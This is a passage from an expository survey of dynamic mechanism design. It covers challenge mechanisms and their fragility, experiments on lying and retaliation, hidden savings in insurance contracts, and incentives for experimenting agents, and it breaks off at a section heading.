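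*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, by Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval (2011), added a labour market. Workers restricted their output substantially when each was tied to one firm. Competition almost eliminated the effect, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. Theoretical work that Gerardi and Maestri cite had reached a similar conclusion about competition for workers who already have an employer. A firm that exploits what it has learned about an able worker may lose her to a rival.

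Pricing is the most active area of application. In an earlier version of the canonical-mechanism paper, Doval and Skreta (2020) considered a seller who meets the same customer for two different purchases. The first purchase reveals something about what she will pay for the second, and the seller may distort the first by providing too much to some customers and too little to others. In an article from Columbia Business School, Doval describes other work in which firms that can see purchase histories set personalised prices but offer fewer products. She also points to online auctions where an algorithm sets reserve prices from past bids, which gives bidders a reason to bid low.

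Limited commitment does not hurt a principal who can sort the types at once and would want to serve them all anyway. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) proves this for a broker who sells data to producers. If he can offer a full menu of contracts, he earns his commitment payoff in the first period in every equilibrium. He loses bargaining power only if he is restricted to simpler contracts, because he then has to sort the producers over time.

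Some lack of commitment can help the principal. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) takes up Townsend's worry about dishonest equilibria and evaluates each mechanism by its worst equilibrium. Under full commitment there is always an equilibrium in which the agent's messages mean nothing, so the principal is guaranteed no more than she would get without any information. A suitable mechanism with partial commitment can eliminate these equilibria and leave only informative ones.

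A ratchet does not always require private information. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a model in which an agent's deviation today changes the later decisions of an uncommitted principal who knows everything relevant about her but does not look far enough ahead to see what she is doing. Unlike the usual ratchet, this effect can benefit both of them. It disappears if the principal's incentive scheme can depend on the history of play.

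## Mechanisms that rest on challenges between agents, 1988 to 2023

Townsend warned that agents may play a dishonest equilibrium of a mechanism meant to elicit honest reports. The danger is greatest when the agents share information that the principal lacks, because nobody else can tell that their reports are false. Suppose a buyer and a seller both see whether a good's quality is high or low, and they want a contract that sets a higher price for high quality. A court will enforce the contract but cannot see the quality, so the price can depend only on what the two report. Contract theorists call such information observable but not verifiable.

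Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, described a mechanism that produces the right price in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. One agent announces the quality, the other may challenge it, and a challenge gives the first agent a choice that reveals whether he lied. The mechanism needs at most three stages. In settings with money or another private good, it can implement almost any rule that links outcomes to states of the world, often with only two agents. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, identified exactly which rules can be implemented this way with three or more agents.

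### Why a single stage fails

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) uses an example by Oliver Hart and John Moore in which a seller makes a good at no cost. The good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. In either case, the parties want to trade at a price equal to the good's true value.

If the buyer and seller each send messages only once, any Nash equilibrium in which they trade at 10 when quality is low is also an equilibrium when quality is high. At low quality, the buyer has no other message that would get him something he prefers to the good at 10, and the seller has none that would get her more than 10. Higher quality does not change the seller's incentives, because she cares only about money. It makes the good worth 4 more to the buyer, but he already gets it for certain, so no alternative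 gains more in value than what he has. He therefore still pays 10 in this equilibrium, though the good is worth 14.

Eric Maskin turned this argument into a general condition. A rule is Maskin monotonic if it keeps selecting an outcome whenever a change in the state does not lower that outcome in anyone's ranking. Maskin proved that a mechanism can implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is monotonic, and the pricing rule is not monotonic.

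Adding stages does not remove the bad Nash equilibrium, because the same argument applies to complete plans for a longer game. Moore and Repullo instead make that equilibrium depend on an empty threat, so subgame perfection rules it out.

### Announcement, challenge and test

In the example, the mechanism works like this:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he says "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
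2. If he says "low", the seller can accept this, and he pays 10. She can also challenge him.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If he buys, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 too, and a coin toss decides who keeps the good.

The third stage is the test. If the good is worth *v*, the buyer gets *v* − 6 from buying it and *v*/2 from the coin toss, so he buys only if *v* is above 12. He therefore buys a high-quality good and refuses a low-quality one. The fine does not affect this choice because he has already paid it.

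The table shows the final payoffs, with the buyer's first. The calculation assumes that if the coin toss leaves the good with the seller, she values it as much as the buyer does.

| What happens | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "high" | 0, 14 (on the path) | −4, 14 |
| "Low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 (on the path) |
| "Low", challenge, buyer buys | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

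The incentives can be checked by working backward from the last move. If quality is high, a buyer who has lied and been challenged accepts the test offer, because he prefers −1 to −2. The seller foresees this and challenges the lie, which gives her 15 instead of 10. Lying would therefore leave the buyer with −1, so he tells the truth and gets 0. If quality is low, the buyer would refuse the test offer, and a challenge would leave the seller with −4 instead of 10. She therefore does not challenge, and he can safely say "low".

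In equilibrium, nobody challenges, pays a fine or takes the test, whatever the quality, so the other six histories never occur. The bad Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never objects, survives only if the buyer would refuse the test offer when the quality is high. That threat is not credible, because he would get 8 by accepting the offer and a coin toss worth 7 by refusing it.

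In the general version, each agent in turn announces his own preferences. If the other agent challenges the announcement, the announcer chooses between two options. He prefers the first if his announcement was true and the second if the challenger is right. The challenger pays a fine if the announcer picks the first option and earns a reward if he picks the second.

This result challenged Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 argument that owning assets matters because contracts cannot depend on unverifiable facts. When a supplier improves a product, the buyer may take the gains when they bargain over the price, and ownership gives the supplier some protection. In 1999 Maskin and Jean Tirole replied that a challenge mechanism could let contracts depend on such facts, though these mechanisms hardly exist in practice.

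### A small doubt about quality

The backward calculation assumes that each party knows the quality, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aghion and colleagues replaced this common knowledge with private signals that are almost always right. In their first version, if high and low quality are equally likely beforehand and the two signals disagree about one time in a hundred, the buyer's signal is correct more than 99 per cent of the time.

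Suppose the buyer always reports his signal honestly. A seller who has seen a high signal and hears "low" concludes that his signal was low and almost certainly correct. She expects him to refuse the test offer, so she does not challenge. A buyer with a high signal can therefore say "low" and pay 10, so he would not be honest. Aghion and colleagues prove that, even if the parties randomise, no sequence of equilibria approaches full honesty by both as the doubt shrinks to zero.

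When the good's quality is common knowledge, the seller knows that a buyer who calls a high-quality good "low" is lying. But once there is a little doubt about quality, an honest buyer sometimes calls such a good "low" too, and a seller who updates by Bayes' rule trusts his report over her own signal.

In their second version, when the signals disagree, the low one is almost always right, whoever saw it. The buyer says "low" whatever he has seen, the seller never challenges, and if she did, he would refuse the test offer. He would take a challenge as evidence that she had seen a low signal and conclude that the quality was low, in which case buying would leave him with −5 and refusing with −4. The seller expects a refusal, so she takes 10 instead of the −2 or −4 that a challenge would bring. A buyer with a high signal therefore gains about 4 by lying, and the seller gets 10 for a good worth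 14, however small the doubt.

This is a sequential equilibrium, in which off-path beliefs must come from small independent mistakes. The beliefs meet this requirement if a seller with a low signal challenges by mistake far more often than one with a high signal. This pattern is odd, since the seller with a high signal has the better reason to challenge, but the definition allows it. If the buyer knew the quality for certain, no pattern of mistakes could change his belief about it.

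Unlike the inspector's belief in sabotage, this belief also satisfies In-Koo Cho's extension of the intuitive criterion to more general games, which rules out deviations that could not benefit the player who makes them. A challenge could benefit the seller, because the buyer might respond by buying at 6, so the criterion does not rule out this equilibrium.

Aghion and colleagues' main theorem covers every mechanism with finitely many states, stages and messages in which everyone sees all earlier messages. Suppose that, under common knowledge, the subgame-perfect equilibria of such a mechanism produce exactly the outcomes prescribed by a rule that is not Maskin monotonic. Then, under some information structures arbitrarily close to common knowledge, the mechanism has sequential equilibria whose outcomes do not approach the prescribed ones in at least one state. The proof starts from the bad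 Nash equilibrium that every such mechanism has, and uses a small doubt to make its empty threats credible. The agents' preferences over outcomes never change, so the result does not rely on types who enjoy sending particular messages.

The theorem shows that some small doubts are harmful even when information is close to common knowledge. It does not show that all small doubts are harmful, or that agents will play the bad equilibrium when a good one exists. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people usually know their own preferences better than others do, and that theorists should consider only doubts consistent with this. That restriction would exclude the second version, in which the seller's low signal overrides what the buyer saw about his own valuation. It helps less with the first, in which the buyer is better informed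 than the seller.

A designer could also accept an outcome close to the intended one. Suppose the contract withholds the good 1 per cent of the time, but lets a buyer who has said "low" pay 0.11 more for certain delivery. Certain delivery is worth an extra 0.10 to him if the quality is low and 0.14 if it is high, so he takes the offer only if he lied. The adjusted rule is Maskin monotonic, and a mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium. However, the rule sometimes requires the parties to forgo a trade that would benefit both, which would give them a strong reason to renegotiate.

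Aghion and colleagues see the fragility as support for Grossman and Hart. They consider a seller who can invest in quality that only the buyer will observe. If the seller owns the good and can use it elsewhere when the buyer declines it, a simple contract leads her to invest almost the efficient amount. They prove that no contract without such an outside option can do as well.

### Lies in the laboratory

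Aghion, Fehr and colleagues ran the main sessions of a large experiment on the mechanism in 2009 and published the results in a journal in 2018 as *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. They recruited 348 students in Melbourne to trade a good worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, with equal odds. If the seller did not challenge the buyer's announced value, he paid half of it. If she did, he paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the good for 25 if he had announced 20, or for 75 if he had announced 70. If he bought, the seller received the price and the fine. If he refused, she also paid 25 and nobody got the good.

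Each student played ten rounds in which both parties knew the quality and ten in which each party saw a separate signal that was right either 95 or 90 per cent of the time. Partners changed every round.

| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who announced 20 | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a high signal who challenged an announcement of 20 | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
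| Sellers with a low signal who challenged an announcement of 20 | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyers with a low signal who announced 20 and bought after a challenge | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

Without noise, the last two stages went almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged lies and left honest buyers alone, and buyers who had lied accepted the test offer more than 90 per cent of the time. The first stage did not fit the theory, because buyers lied in nearly a third of their announcements about high-quality goods and were still lying in about a quarter of them in the last rounds.

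To find out why, Aghion and colleagues ran further sessions with 90 students and paid the buyers for accurate predictions. Buyers expected sellers to challenge an honest announcement of 70 with a probability of 30.4 per cent and a lie with a probability of 58.7 per cent. Sellers actually challenged 9.1 per cent of these honest announcements and 85.0 per cent of lies. A buyer with a high-quality good gets 35 from an honest announcement, or −25 if the seller challenges it. He gets 60 from a lie, or 20 if the seller challenges it. Honesty therefore earns more on average at the true rates (about 29.5, against 26 for lying), but lying earns more at the rates buyers expected (about 37, against 17 for honesty).

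Many buyers still told the truth, and in 73 per cent of those cases their own predictions implied that lying would earn them more. Some of the honesty therefore came from a dislike of lying and not from the mechanism's incentives. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux have studied how a designer could use that dislike. If the dislike is common knowledge, much simpler mechanisms are enough.

Experience did little to correct the buyers' fears. About a quarter of the buyers in the further sessions lied in every one of the last ten rounds, and they accounted for nearly two thirds of all the lies. Such a buyer can keep lying, facing a challenge and buying at the test price without seeing evidence against his belief, because he never learns how sellers respond to the truth. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, which requires beliefs to match only what a player can observe.

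Aghion and colleagues then tested this explanation by removing the seller's right to challenge an announcement of 70. In the second half of these sessions, buyers lied 7.1 per cent of the time without noise and 27.0 per cent of the time with 10 per cent noise. Fear of a wrongful challenge thus explains most of the lying when quality is certain, but much of the lying remains when quality is uncertain.

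Even a very small doubt mattered, since buyers lied about as often when signals were right 99 per cent of the time as they did with 5 per cent noise.

These results fit the idea that the mechanism is fragile, but they do not test the 2012 theorem directly. Here the two signals were equally reliable. If sellers challenged only after seeing a high signal, an honest buyer with a low signal who was challenged would infer that the two signals contradicted each other. He would then value the good at 45 on average and buy it for 25, which would make it profitable for a seller to challenge even after a low signal. The last two rows of the table show both behaviours. The extra lying is harder to explain. In the mixed equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues consider most plausible, buyers report high signals honestly if players are selfish, and lie only if they also like to punish sellers who challenge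 them.

Economists could observe how sellers respond to lies only because the mechanism failed to make every buyer tell the truth. But lies occurred in every session, so they did not surprise the sellers. The results are therefore good evidence of how people reason about later moves and how far they trust others to do the same, but much weaker evidence of what people believe after an event that seemed impossible. The experimenters also asked players what their partners would do, but did not ask buyers how likely they thought high quality was after a challenge. The buyers' purchases are only indirect evidence of that belief. Maskin suggested that the experiment also differs from real contracts because parties who write their own mechanism can first discuss how they will play it.

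### Retaliation

In that experiment, Aghion and colleagues deliberately made revenge expensive for buyers. A buyer who lied and then refused the test offer gave up 45 to cost the seller 75, or 60 cents for each dollar of damage. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) studied a mechanism in which revenge was cheap.

A seller first chose between low effort, which cost her 30 and produced a good worth 120, and high effort, which cost her 120 and produced a good worth 260. The buyer then announced any value from 100 to 300 in steps of 20. The price rose with the announced value, from 70 for an announcement of 100 to 190 for an announcement of 260. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could buy the good for 5 more than the value he had announced. If he refused to buy, the seller also paid 250. In theory, the seller chooses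 high effort, the buyer announces the true value, and each earns a profit of 70. The main experiment and its variations involved 280 students, who played ten rounds with the mechanism and then ten in which either party could opt out of it.

Most buyers understated the value slightly, and sellers seldom challenged them. When sellers did, buyers refused the test offer about 80 per cent of the time, and both sides paid the fine. Suppose the good is worth 260 and the buyer says 240. If the seller challenges him, he can still make 15 by buying at 245. Refusing costs him that 15 and costs the seller 745, since she pays 250 instead of receiving 495, so he gives up about two cents for each dollar she loses.

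The seller has no comparable way to punish a small lie. She gets 175 if she lets it pass and loses 250 if she challenges it and the buyer refuses, so a challenge that ends in refusal costs her 425. It costs the buyer 335, so she would have to be willing to pay $1.27 for every dollar he loses. Sellers expected buyers to refuse and therefore did not challenge small lies, and buyers correctly expected those lies to succeed.

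Carelessness cannot explain the refusals, because careless buyers would also have bought when they should have refused. The students had also answered a questionnaire two weeks earlier. Fehr and colleagues found that buyers who described themselves in it as more inclined to return unkindness were more likely to tell small lies, presumably because they knew they would retaliate against a challenge.

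In the experiment, people paid the large fines, which are harmless in theory because nobody pays them in equilibrium. Most pairs opted out of the mechanism when they could. Lowering the fine while keeping the theoretical incentives intact helped little. With the lower fine, buyers still refused 65 per cent of the test offers after small lies, only 34.5 per cent of announcements were honest, and pairs kept the mechanism 36 per cent of the time.

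These refusals look like a failure of backward induction only if buyers care about nothing but money. A buyer who would gladly pay two cents to make the seller lose a dollar acts optimally by refusing at that history, so his threat to refuse is credible. In that case, the designer assumed the wrong payoffs. An experimenter who sees only the refusal cannot tell a mistake from a taste for revenge, which is why the questionnaire and the pattern of errors matter.

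The 2021 version of this work, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, adds retaliation to the theory. In its online appendix, Fehr and colleagues assume that aggrieved players will give up some of their own money to hurt whoever wronged them. They prove that unless the price is the same in every state, every challenge mechanism of the standard form fails for some distribution of this trait, even if buyers and sellers are equally vengeful on average. They also designed a mechanism meant to make the seller feel aggrieved exactly when she should challenge, and it achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency in the laboratory.

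### Reporting at the same time

In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) cut the mechanism to two stages and had the agents report simultaneously. In the 2012 example, the seller abandoned a correct signal because she had already heard the buyer say "low". Simultaneous reporting prevents this because neither agent hears the other's report before making their own.

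They also assumed less about how agents reason. Their mechanism implements any rule under initial rationalizability when information is complete. This solution concept assumes that agents choose optimally given their beliefs and start out certain that everyone else does too, but it does not restrict their beliefs in this way after an unexpected move. The mechanism therefore does not need agents to interpret such a move in one particular way.

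Chen and colleagues prove that the mechanism withstands small amounts of incomplete information. If the mechanism is finite, this protection must have limits, because the 2012 theorem covers mechanisms with simultaneous moves. By that theorem, some small doubt will still create a bad sequential equilibrium for any rule that is not Maskin monotonic.

In experiments, the mechanism was good at inducing honesty with both complete and incomplete information. Chen and colleagues report that it outperformed various earlier proposals on honesty and efficiency. Participants were also willing to use it when they had the choice, whereas most pairs in the experiment by Fehr and colleagues had opted out.

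## Deviations that pay only in combination, 1990 to 2019

A challenge mechanism requires a second agent who saw what the first one did, and often there is none. An unemployed worker, for example, privately chooses how hard to look for a job and how much of her benefit to save. The insurer sees only whether she finds work. Her savings are a hidden state that carries into the next period and changes her incentives there. She can gain by deviating in effort and saving together even when deviating in either one alone would not benefit her.

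### Why the best contract makes the agent want to save

A contract covers two periods. In the first, the agent consumes c₀ and decides whether to work. In the second, she consumes c₁, which is higher after a success than after a failure. The interest rate is zero, neither side discounts the future, and we first assume that the principal can see and control the agent's savings.

Suppose he lowers her utility today by a small amount ε and raises it tomorrow by ε, whatever the result. Her total utility stays the same. So does the gap in utility between success and failure, which is her reason to work. The change saves him ε/u′(c₀) of consumption today and costs him ε/u′(c₁) tomorrow. If the saving and the expected cost differed, he could gain by making this change or its reverse. In the cheapest contract, therefore,

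1/u′(c₀) = E[ 1/u′(c₁) ].

This is the inverse Euler equation, which William Rogerson derived for hidden effort in 1985. An agent who could save and borrow freely would satisfy the ordinary Euler equation, u′(c₀) = E[u′(c₁)]. When c₁ is uncertain, the inverse equation instead implies u′(c₀) < E[u′(c₁)], because the reciprocal of an average is smaller than the average of the reciprocals. The agent would value a little extra consumption more tomorrow than today, so she wants to save. The principal has to prevent this, since savings would make failure less harmful to her and weaken her reason to work. Cole and Kocherlakota (1998), in *Efficient Borrowing and Savings Constraint*, noted that every existing dynamic model with informational frictions made it efficient to keep poor people from saving as much as they would like.

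Now suppose utility is the natural logarithm of consumption. Success has probability 1/2 if the agent works and 1/4 if she shirks, and working costs her 0.25 ln 4, or about 0.35. She works only if the higher chance of success is worth at least that much to her, which requires her to consume at least four times as much after a success as after a failure. With logarithmic utility, 1/u′(c) equals c, so the inverse Euler equation requires consumption today to equal expected consumption tomorrow. A contract that gives her 2 today and either 3.2 or 0.8 tomorrow meets both conditions. Under it, an extra unit of consumption is worth 0.5 to her today and 0.78 tomorrow. If she could save secretly, she would save about 0.31 even while working.

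### Shirking and saving together

If the principal can't see her savings, he might try to remove the temptation by moving consumption from today to tomorrow. A contract that gives her 1.6 today and 4 or 1 tomorrow provides the same total utility, and it passes a separate test for each departure:

- If she works, an extra unit is worth 1/1.6 = 0.625 today and ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 0.625 tomorrow. Saving alone does not pay.
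- If she shirks and saves nothing, her expected utility from consumption falls by 0.25 ln 4, exactly the cost of the effort she avoids. Shirking alone leaves her indifferent.

But once she shirks, failure has a probability of 3/4, and an extra unit tomorrow is worth ¼ × ¼ + ¾ × 1 = 0.8125. She now has a reason to save. Her best choice is to put aside about 0.17, which leaves her with 1.43 today and 4.17 or 1.17 tomorrow. Her utility from consumption is then

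ln 1.43 + ¼ ln 4.17 + ¾ ln 1.17 ≈ 0.832,

compared with 0.817 if she shirks without saving. The combination therefore gains her about 0.016. Had she worked, saving the same 0.17 would have cost her 0.013.

To deter the combination, the principal has to reward success more. The last contract in this table does so, and an agent who works gets about the same total utility from it as from the other two.

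| What the principal deters | Today | After success | After failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking, when he controls savings | 2.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Shirking alone and saving alone | 1.60 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.10 |
| Shirking and saving together as well | 1.58 | 4.20 | 0.98 | 4.17 |

The one-shot deviation principle still holds here. If the agent chooses her effort first and her savings afterwards, her best plan after shirking is to save, and given that plan, shirking is a profitable one-shot deviation. The middle contract appears to deter shirking only if the principal assumes that a shirker saves as little as an honest worker.

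In longer contracts, hidden wealth builds up. The methods for hidden income tracked what each type of agent who had lied could expect, but an agent with hidden savings may hold any amount, so the record would need infinitely many entries.

### Hidden storage and the limits of insurance

When the agent's income and savings are both hidden, the principal may be unable to insure her at all. In *Efficient Allocations with Hidden Income and Hidden Storage*, Cole and Kocherlakota (2001) studied people whose incomes vary independently from year to year and who can secretly store goods at a fixed return but can't secretly borrow.

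Suppose stored goods earn no return, and the principal gives 3 units today to anyone who reports a low income, then takes back 2 tomorrow. A person with a high income can claim to be poor, store 2 units for the repayment and keep the third. The principal therefore can't give people who report low incomes transfers of greater total value. He could give more to those who report high incomes without tempting anyone to lie, but that would be the opposite of insurance. In the efficient arrangement, everyone's transfers have the same total value, and the principal can only improve the timing of consumption. People can achieve the same timing without him by trading risk-free bonds among themselves.

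Cole and Kocherlakota proved that when people can secretly save but not borrow, the bond-market allocation is the best incentive-compatible one. The proof assumes that people do not become more averse to a given gamble as they get richer. It also requires a high enough return on storage or a low enough worst income, since otherwise people would want to borrow more in total than society has stored. Franklin Allen had reached a similar result in 1985 for an agent who can secretly borrow as well as save. Such an agent always claims whichever income history brings the most valuable transfers, so only one allocation is incentive compatible, whereas secret storage alone allows many.

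The principal can provide more insurance when effort is hidden than when income is hidden. In *On the first-order approach in principal–agent models with hidden borrowing and lending*, Ábrahám, Koehne and Pavoni (2011) proved under mild assumptions that the optimal contract with hidden effort always provides more insurance than people could arrange through borrowing and lending. The principal can tax good results and subsidise bad ones because a worker can influence her chance of success but can't make sure of a result that escapes the tax. Someone who reports her own income can avoid such a tax by choosing the report that pays best.

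### When it is enough to check small changes

Economists often use the first-order approach to avoid comparing every combination of effort and saving. It replaces a continuum of constraints with two conditions, that the agent cannot gain from a slight change in effort and cannot gain from a slight change in saving. Kocherlakota (2004) showed in *Figuring out the Impact of Hidden Savings on Optimal Unemployment Insurance* that this approach can fail.

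In the logarithmic example, suppose the agent can choose any level of effort between none and full, and that her cost and the probability of success rise linearly with effort. At the contract that pays 1.6 today, both first-order conditions hold, yet shirking and saving together still makes her better off. If she cuts her effort by a tenth and saves the best amount, she gains about 0.0002, roughly a hundredth of what she gains by shirking completely. The gain grows with the square of the deviation, so the first-order conditions, which test only slopes, do not detect it.

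Let U(e, b) be the agent's utility from effort *e* and savings *b*, with subscripts for derivatives. If U is concave in each choice separately, it is concave in both together when

U_ee × U_bb ≥ (U_eb)²

at every *e* and *b*. The left side reflects how quickly she loses by moving away from the plan in one direction at a time. U_eb measures how much cutting effort raises the value of saving. When effort has a constant cost per unit and a constant effect on the odds, U_ee is zero, so the condition fails whenever effort affects the value of saving at all.

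Ábrahám and colleagues found three conditions under which the first-order approach is valid in a two-period contract:

- The agent does not become more averse to a given gamble as she gets richer.
- Better results are stronger evidence of effort.
- The distribution function of results is log-convex in effort. In other words, each further unit of effort removes no larger a share of the remaining chance of a result at or below any given level.

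The example violates the last condition. The first half of the agent's effort lowers the chance of failure by a sixth, from 0.75 to 0.625, and the second half lowers it by a fifth, to 0.5.

In the proof, the agent's expected loss from falling short of the best result is a sum of products, each multiplying a probability that depends only on her effort by a utility gap that depends only on her savings. If both factors are log-convex, their product is log-convex and therefore convex, which would not be guaranteed if the factors were merely convex. The first condition makes the utility gaps log-convex, and the third makes the probabilities log-convex. The second helps ensure that consumption rises with the result, so that the gaps have the right sign.

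These conditions cover many of the models economists use, but the proof does not extend easily beyond two periods. Noah Williams had given general conditions for continuous-time contracts, which a savings account with a fixed interest rate does not satisfy. *Principal-agent problems with hidden savings in continuous time* (2022) established the approach for that setting by a different method. The principal designs the payments so that the agent chooses to save nothing, and he tracks both her promised utility and her marginal utility.

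### Unemployment insurance when the first-order approach fails

Kocherlakota solved the unemployment problem with a linear cost of search effort. In his contract, the worker's consumption stays constant while she is unemployed and jumps to a higher constant level when she finds a job, however long the search took. He assumed that the insurer wants an intermediate level of effort, which under a linear cost requires the worker to be indifferent between all levels of effort. She would then gain by shirking and saving together if saving were attractive. The contract prevents this by keeping her poor enough today that she would rather borrow.

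Mitchell and Zhang (2010), in *Unemployment Insurance with Hidden Savings*, dropped that assumption. They used a linear cost of effort and a utility function under which aversion to a given gamble does not depend on wealth. They found that the insurer does best to require either full effort until the worker finds a job or no effort at all, possibly after an initial lottery between the two. When the insurer requires full effort, the honest worker wants neither to save nor to borrow.

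The incentive constraint that limits the contract is the one for a worker who has shirked, by not searching for a job, and saved in every period so far. She expects to stay unemployed, so she saves, and her savings make it easier to shirk again. Checking only the incentives of a worker who has always searched would therefore miss this constraint, even if the check covered large deviations as well as small ones.

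Hidden savings also make a worker's consumption fall faster during unemployment than it would if the insurer could observe the savings. Even so, the government can implement the contract with benefits that rise during unemployment and a constant tax on those who have found work, because workers can save or borrow to smooth their consumption. *Optimal Unemployment Insurance with Directed Search* (2023) lets workers also choose between jobs that demand more or less effort. In that model, the government should tax earnings at the margin to discourage high-effort jobs. This result holds when savings are observable and, for one class of preferences, when they are hidden.

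### The shirker knows why the project failed

An agent can also carry private knowledge forward. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, studied an investor who funds an entrepreneur's research project without knowing whether it can succeed. A good project succeeds with probability λ in any period in which the entrepreneur invests the money, and a bad one never does. If α is the probability that the project is good, a period of honest but unsuccessful work lowers it to

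α′ = α(1 − λ) / (1 − λα).

If the entrepreneur secretly diverts the money, the project is certain to fail and she learns nothing from the failure, so her belief stays at α. The investor thinks she invested, so his belief falls to α′.

A two-period example, with effort in place of money, shows how much this difference in beliefs is worth. A project is good with probability 1/2, and λ = 1/2. Working costs the agent 1 per period. At the start of each period, the principal sets a bonus for success. The principal can't charge the agent for failure, and values success enough to want her to work in both periods.

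1. After a failure in the first period, the principal lowers his belief to 1/3. Work in the second period then succeeds with probability 1/6, so he offers a bonus of 6, which just covers an honest agent's effort.
2. An agent who shirked in the first period still believes that the project is good with probability 1/2. She expects to succeed with probability 1/4, so the same bonus is worth 6/4 − 1 = 0.5 to her after the cost of effort.
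3. In the first period, working must therefore bring her at least 0.5. A bonus of *w* does this if w/4 − 1 ≥ 0.5, so the principal has to offer 6. A bonus of 4 would be enough if there were no second period.

The agent's rent is 0.5, and all of it comes from the difference in beliefs. If the principal could see that she had shirked, he would keep his belief at 1/2 and offer 4 in the second period, which would leave her no rent. Without the extra pay in the first period, shirking would be profitable only if she also worked later for a bonus based on the principal's pessimism.

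Honest work can also fail, so the principal's pessimism follows from Bayes' rule, unlike the inspector's belief in sabotage. A stricter equilibrium concept would therefore not change the principal's belief or the agent's rent.

Adding a third period raises the agent's total rent from 0.5 to 2. After two failures the principal's belief is 1/5, and he has to offer a bonus of 10. That bonus makes earlier shirking more attractive, so the bonuses in the first two periods must also rise to 10. *Incentives for experimenting agents* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2013) describes this as a dynamic agency cost, because motivating an agent now costs more when she can earn more after a failure. The principal therefore has a reason to make the future less rewarding for her. In the paper's efficient equilibria, the agent experiments as much as possible at first, and the relationship then switches to its worst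 continuation.

Bergemann and Hege found that when neither the investor nor the entrepreneur can commit to future terms, the investor does worse by watching her closely. If he sees her divert the money, he learns nothing about the project from the failure, so it still looks worth funding and she can ask again. If he can't see what she does, he becomes more pessimistic after every failure and eventually stops funding it. That limit on future funding makes diversion less attractive, and in their model this effect outweighs the extra rent she earns from her private information.

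Commitment changes the result again, because a principal who can fix the whole contract in advance and charge an entry fee could recover the 0.5 in the two-period example. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) proved in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* that such a principal achieves the efficient outcome if he knows the agent's ability. If he does not, he must work out how hard an able agent would work under a contract meant for a less able one, which is not obvious because an able agent learns more from failure. Suppose a good project succeeds with probability 0.8 for an able agent and 0.4 for a less able one, and both initially believe the project is good with probability 1/2. After one failure, the able agent's chance of success on the next attempt is about 0.13, lower than the less able agent's 0.15.

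Halac and colleagues found that the principal typically makes the less able agent stop too early, to limit what an able agent could gain by taking the less able agent's contract. That contract can pay bonuses for success that rise over time. Discounting also makes the bonuses rise in the two-period example. If the agent values the second period at 0.9 of the first, the first bonus needs to be only 5.8, while the second stays at 6.

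### Why the rent does not fade in long relationships

In *The Curse of Long Horizons*, Bhaskar and Mailath (2018) considered a worker and an employer who are both unsure how difficult a job is. The employer can commit to wages only one period at a time, but he can make the worker pay after bad results. He can therefore hold an honest worker to the value of her outside option, and she never collects the shirker's rent. To deter shirking, however, he has to tie her pay more closely to results and compensate her for the added risk.

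It would be natural to expect this cost to level off in a long relationship, since both sides eventually learn how difficult the job is and their beliefs converge. Bhaskar and Mailath proved that it keeps growing. Let π be the probability that a worker who has shirked gives to the job being easy, μ the employer's lower probability, and *t* the number of periods left. Her private optimism is worth at least

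(π − μ) K t,

where K is a positive constant.

The value of optimism to a worker who has shirked feeds back from later periods to earlier ones. In the last period, this optimism is worth a little. The employer must therefore offer steeper incentives in the period before, which make optimism more valuable there too. That requires still steeper incentives one period earlier, and so on back to the start. Each period's results close part of the gap in beliefs, but the steeper incentives add at least as much value to optimism as the narrowing gap removes. In an example with two possible results, Bhaskar and Mailath found that without this feedback the value of optimism would have an upper limit, however long the relationship lasted.

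The linear bound applies whenever the job has only two possible results and the worker's outside option does not depend on the job's difficulty. With more than two results, it requires that an easier job affect the odds in the same way as greater effort. Under these conditions, an employer in a long enough relationship should not try to induce effort in every period. This conclusion can reverse if the worker's outside option rises steeply with what the public believes about her. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that workers whose market wage depends on their reputation may work hard without any bonus, because shirking would make them look less able.

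## The envelope formula and the test for global incentives, 2000 to 2025

When the agent takes no hidden actions and her only private information is a type that changes over time, the principal can often calculate what it will cost him to get honest reports before he sets any payments. He can do this if the agent values a dollar equally in every period, whatever her type. This condition excludes the risk-averse agents in the insurance models but fits many sales, auctions and procurement contracts.

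David Baron and David Besanko made the calculation in 1984 for a regulator who deals with a natural monopoly over two periods. In 2000 Pascal Courty and Hao Li applied it to tickets sold in advance, where a traveller knows something about her plans but not yet what the trip will be worth to her. They also gave conditions under which the resulting contract deters every lie, not only small ones. In 2007 Péter Eső and Balázs Szentes extended the analysis to auctions with several bidders, separating each bidder's later information into the part predictable from her first type and an independent shock. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach* (2014), Pavan, Segal and Toikka combined these ideas into a general theory for any number of agents and periods.

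### A sale over three periods

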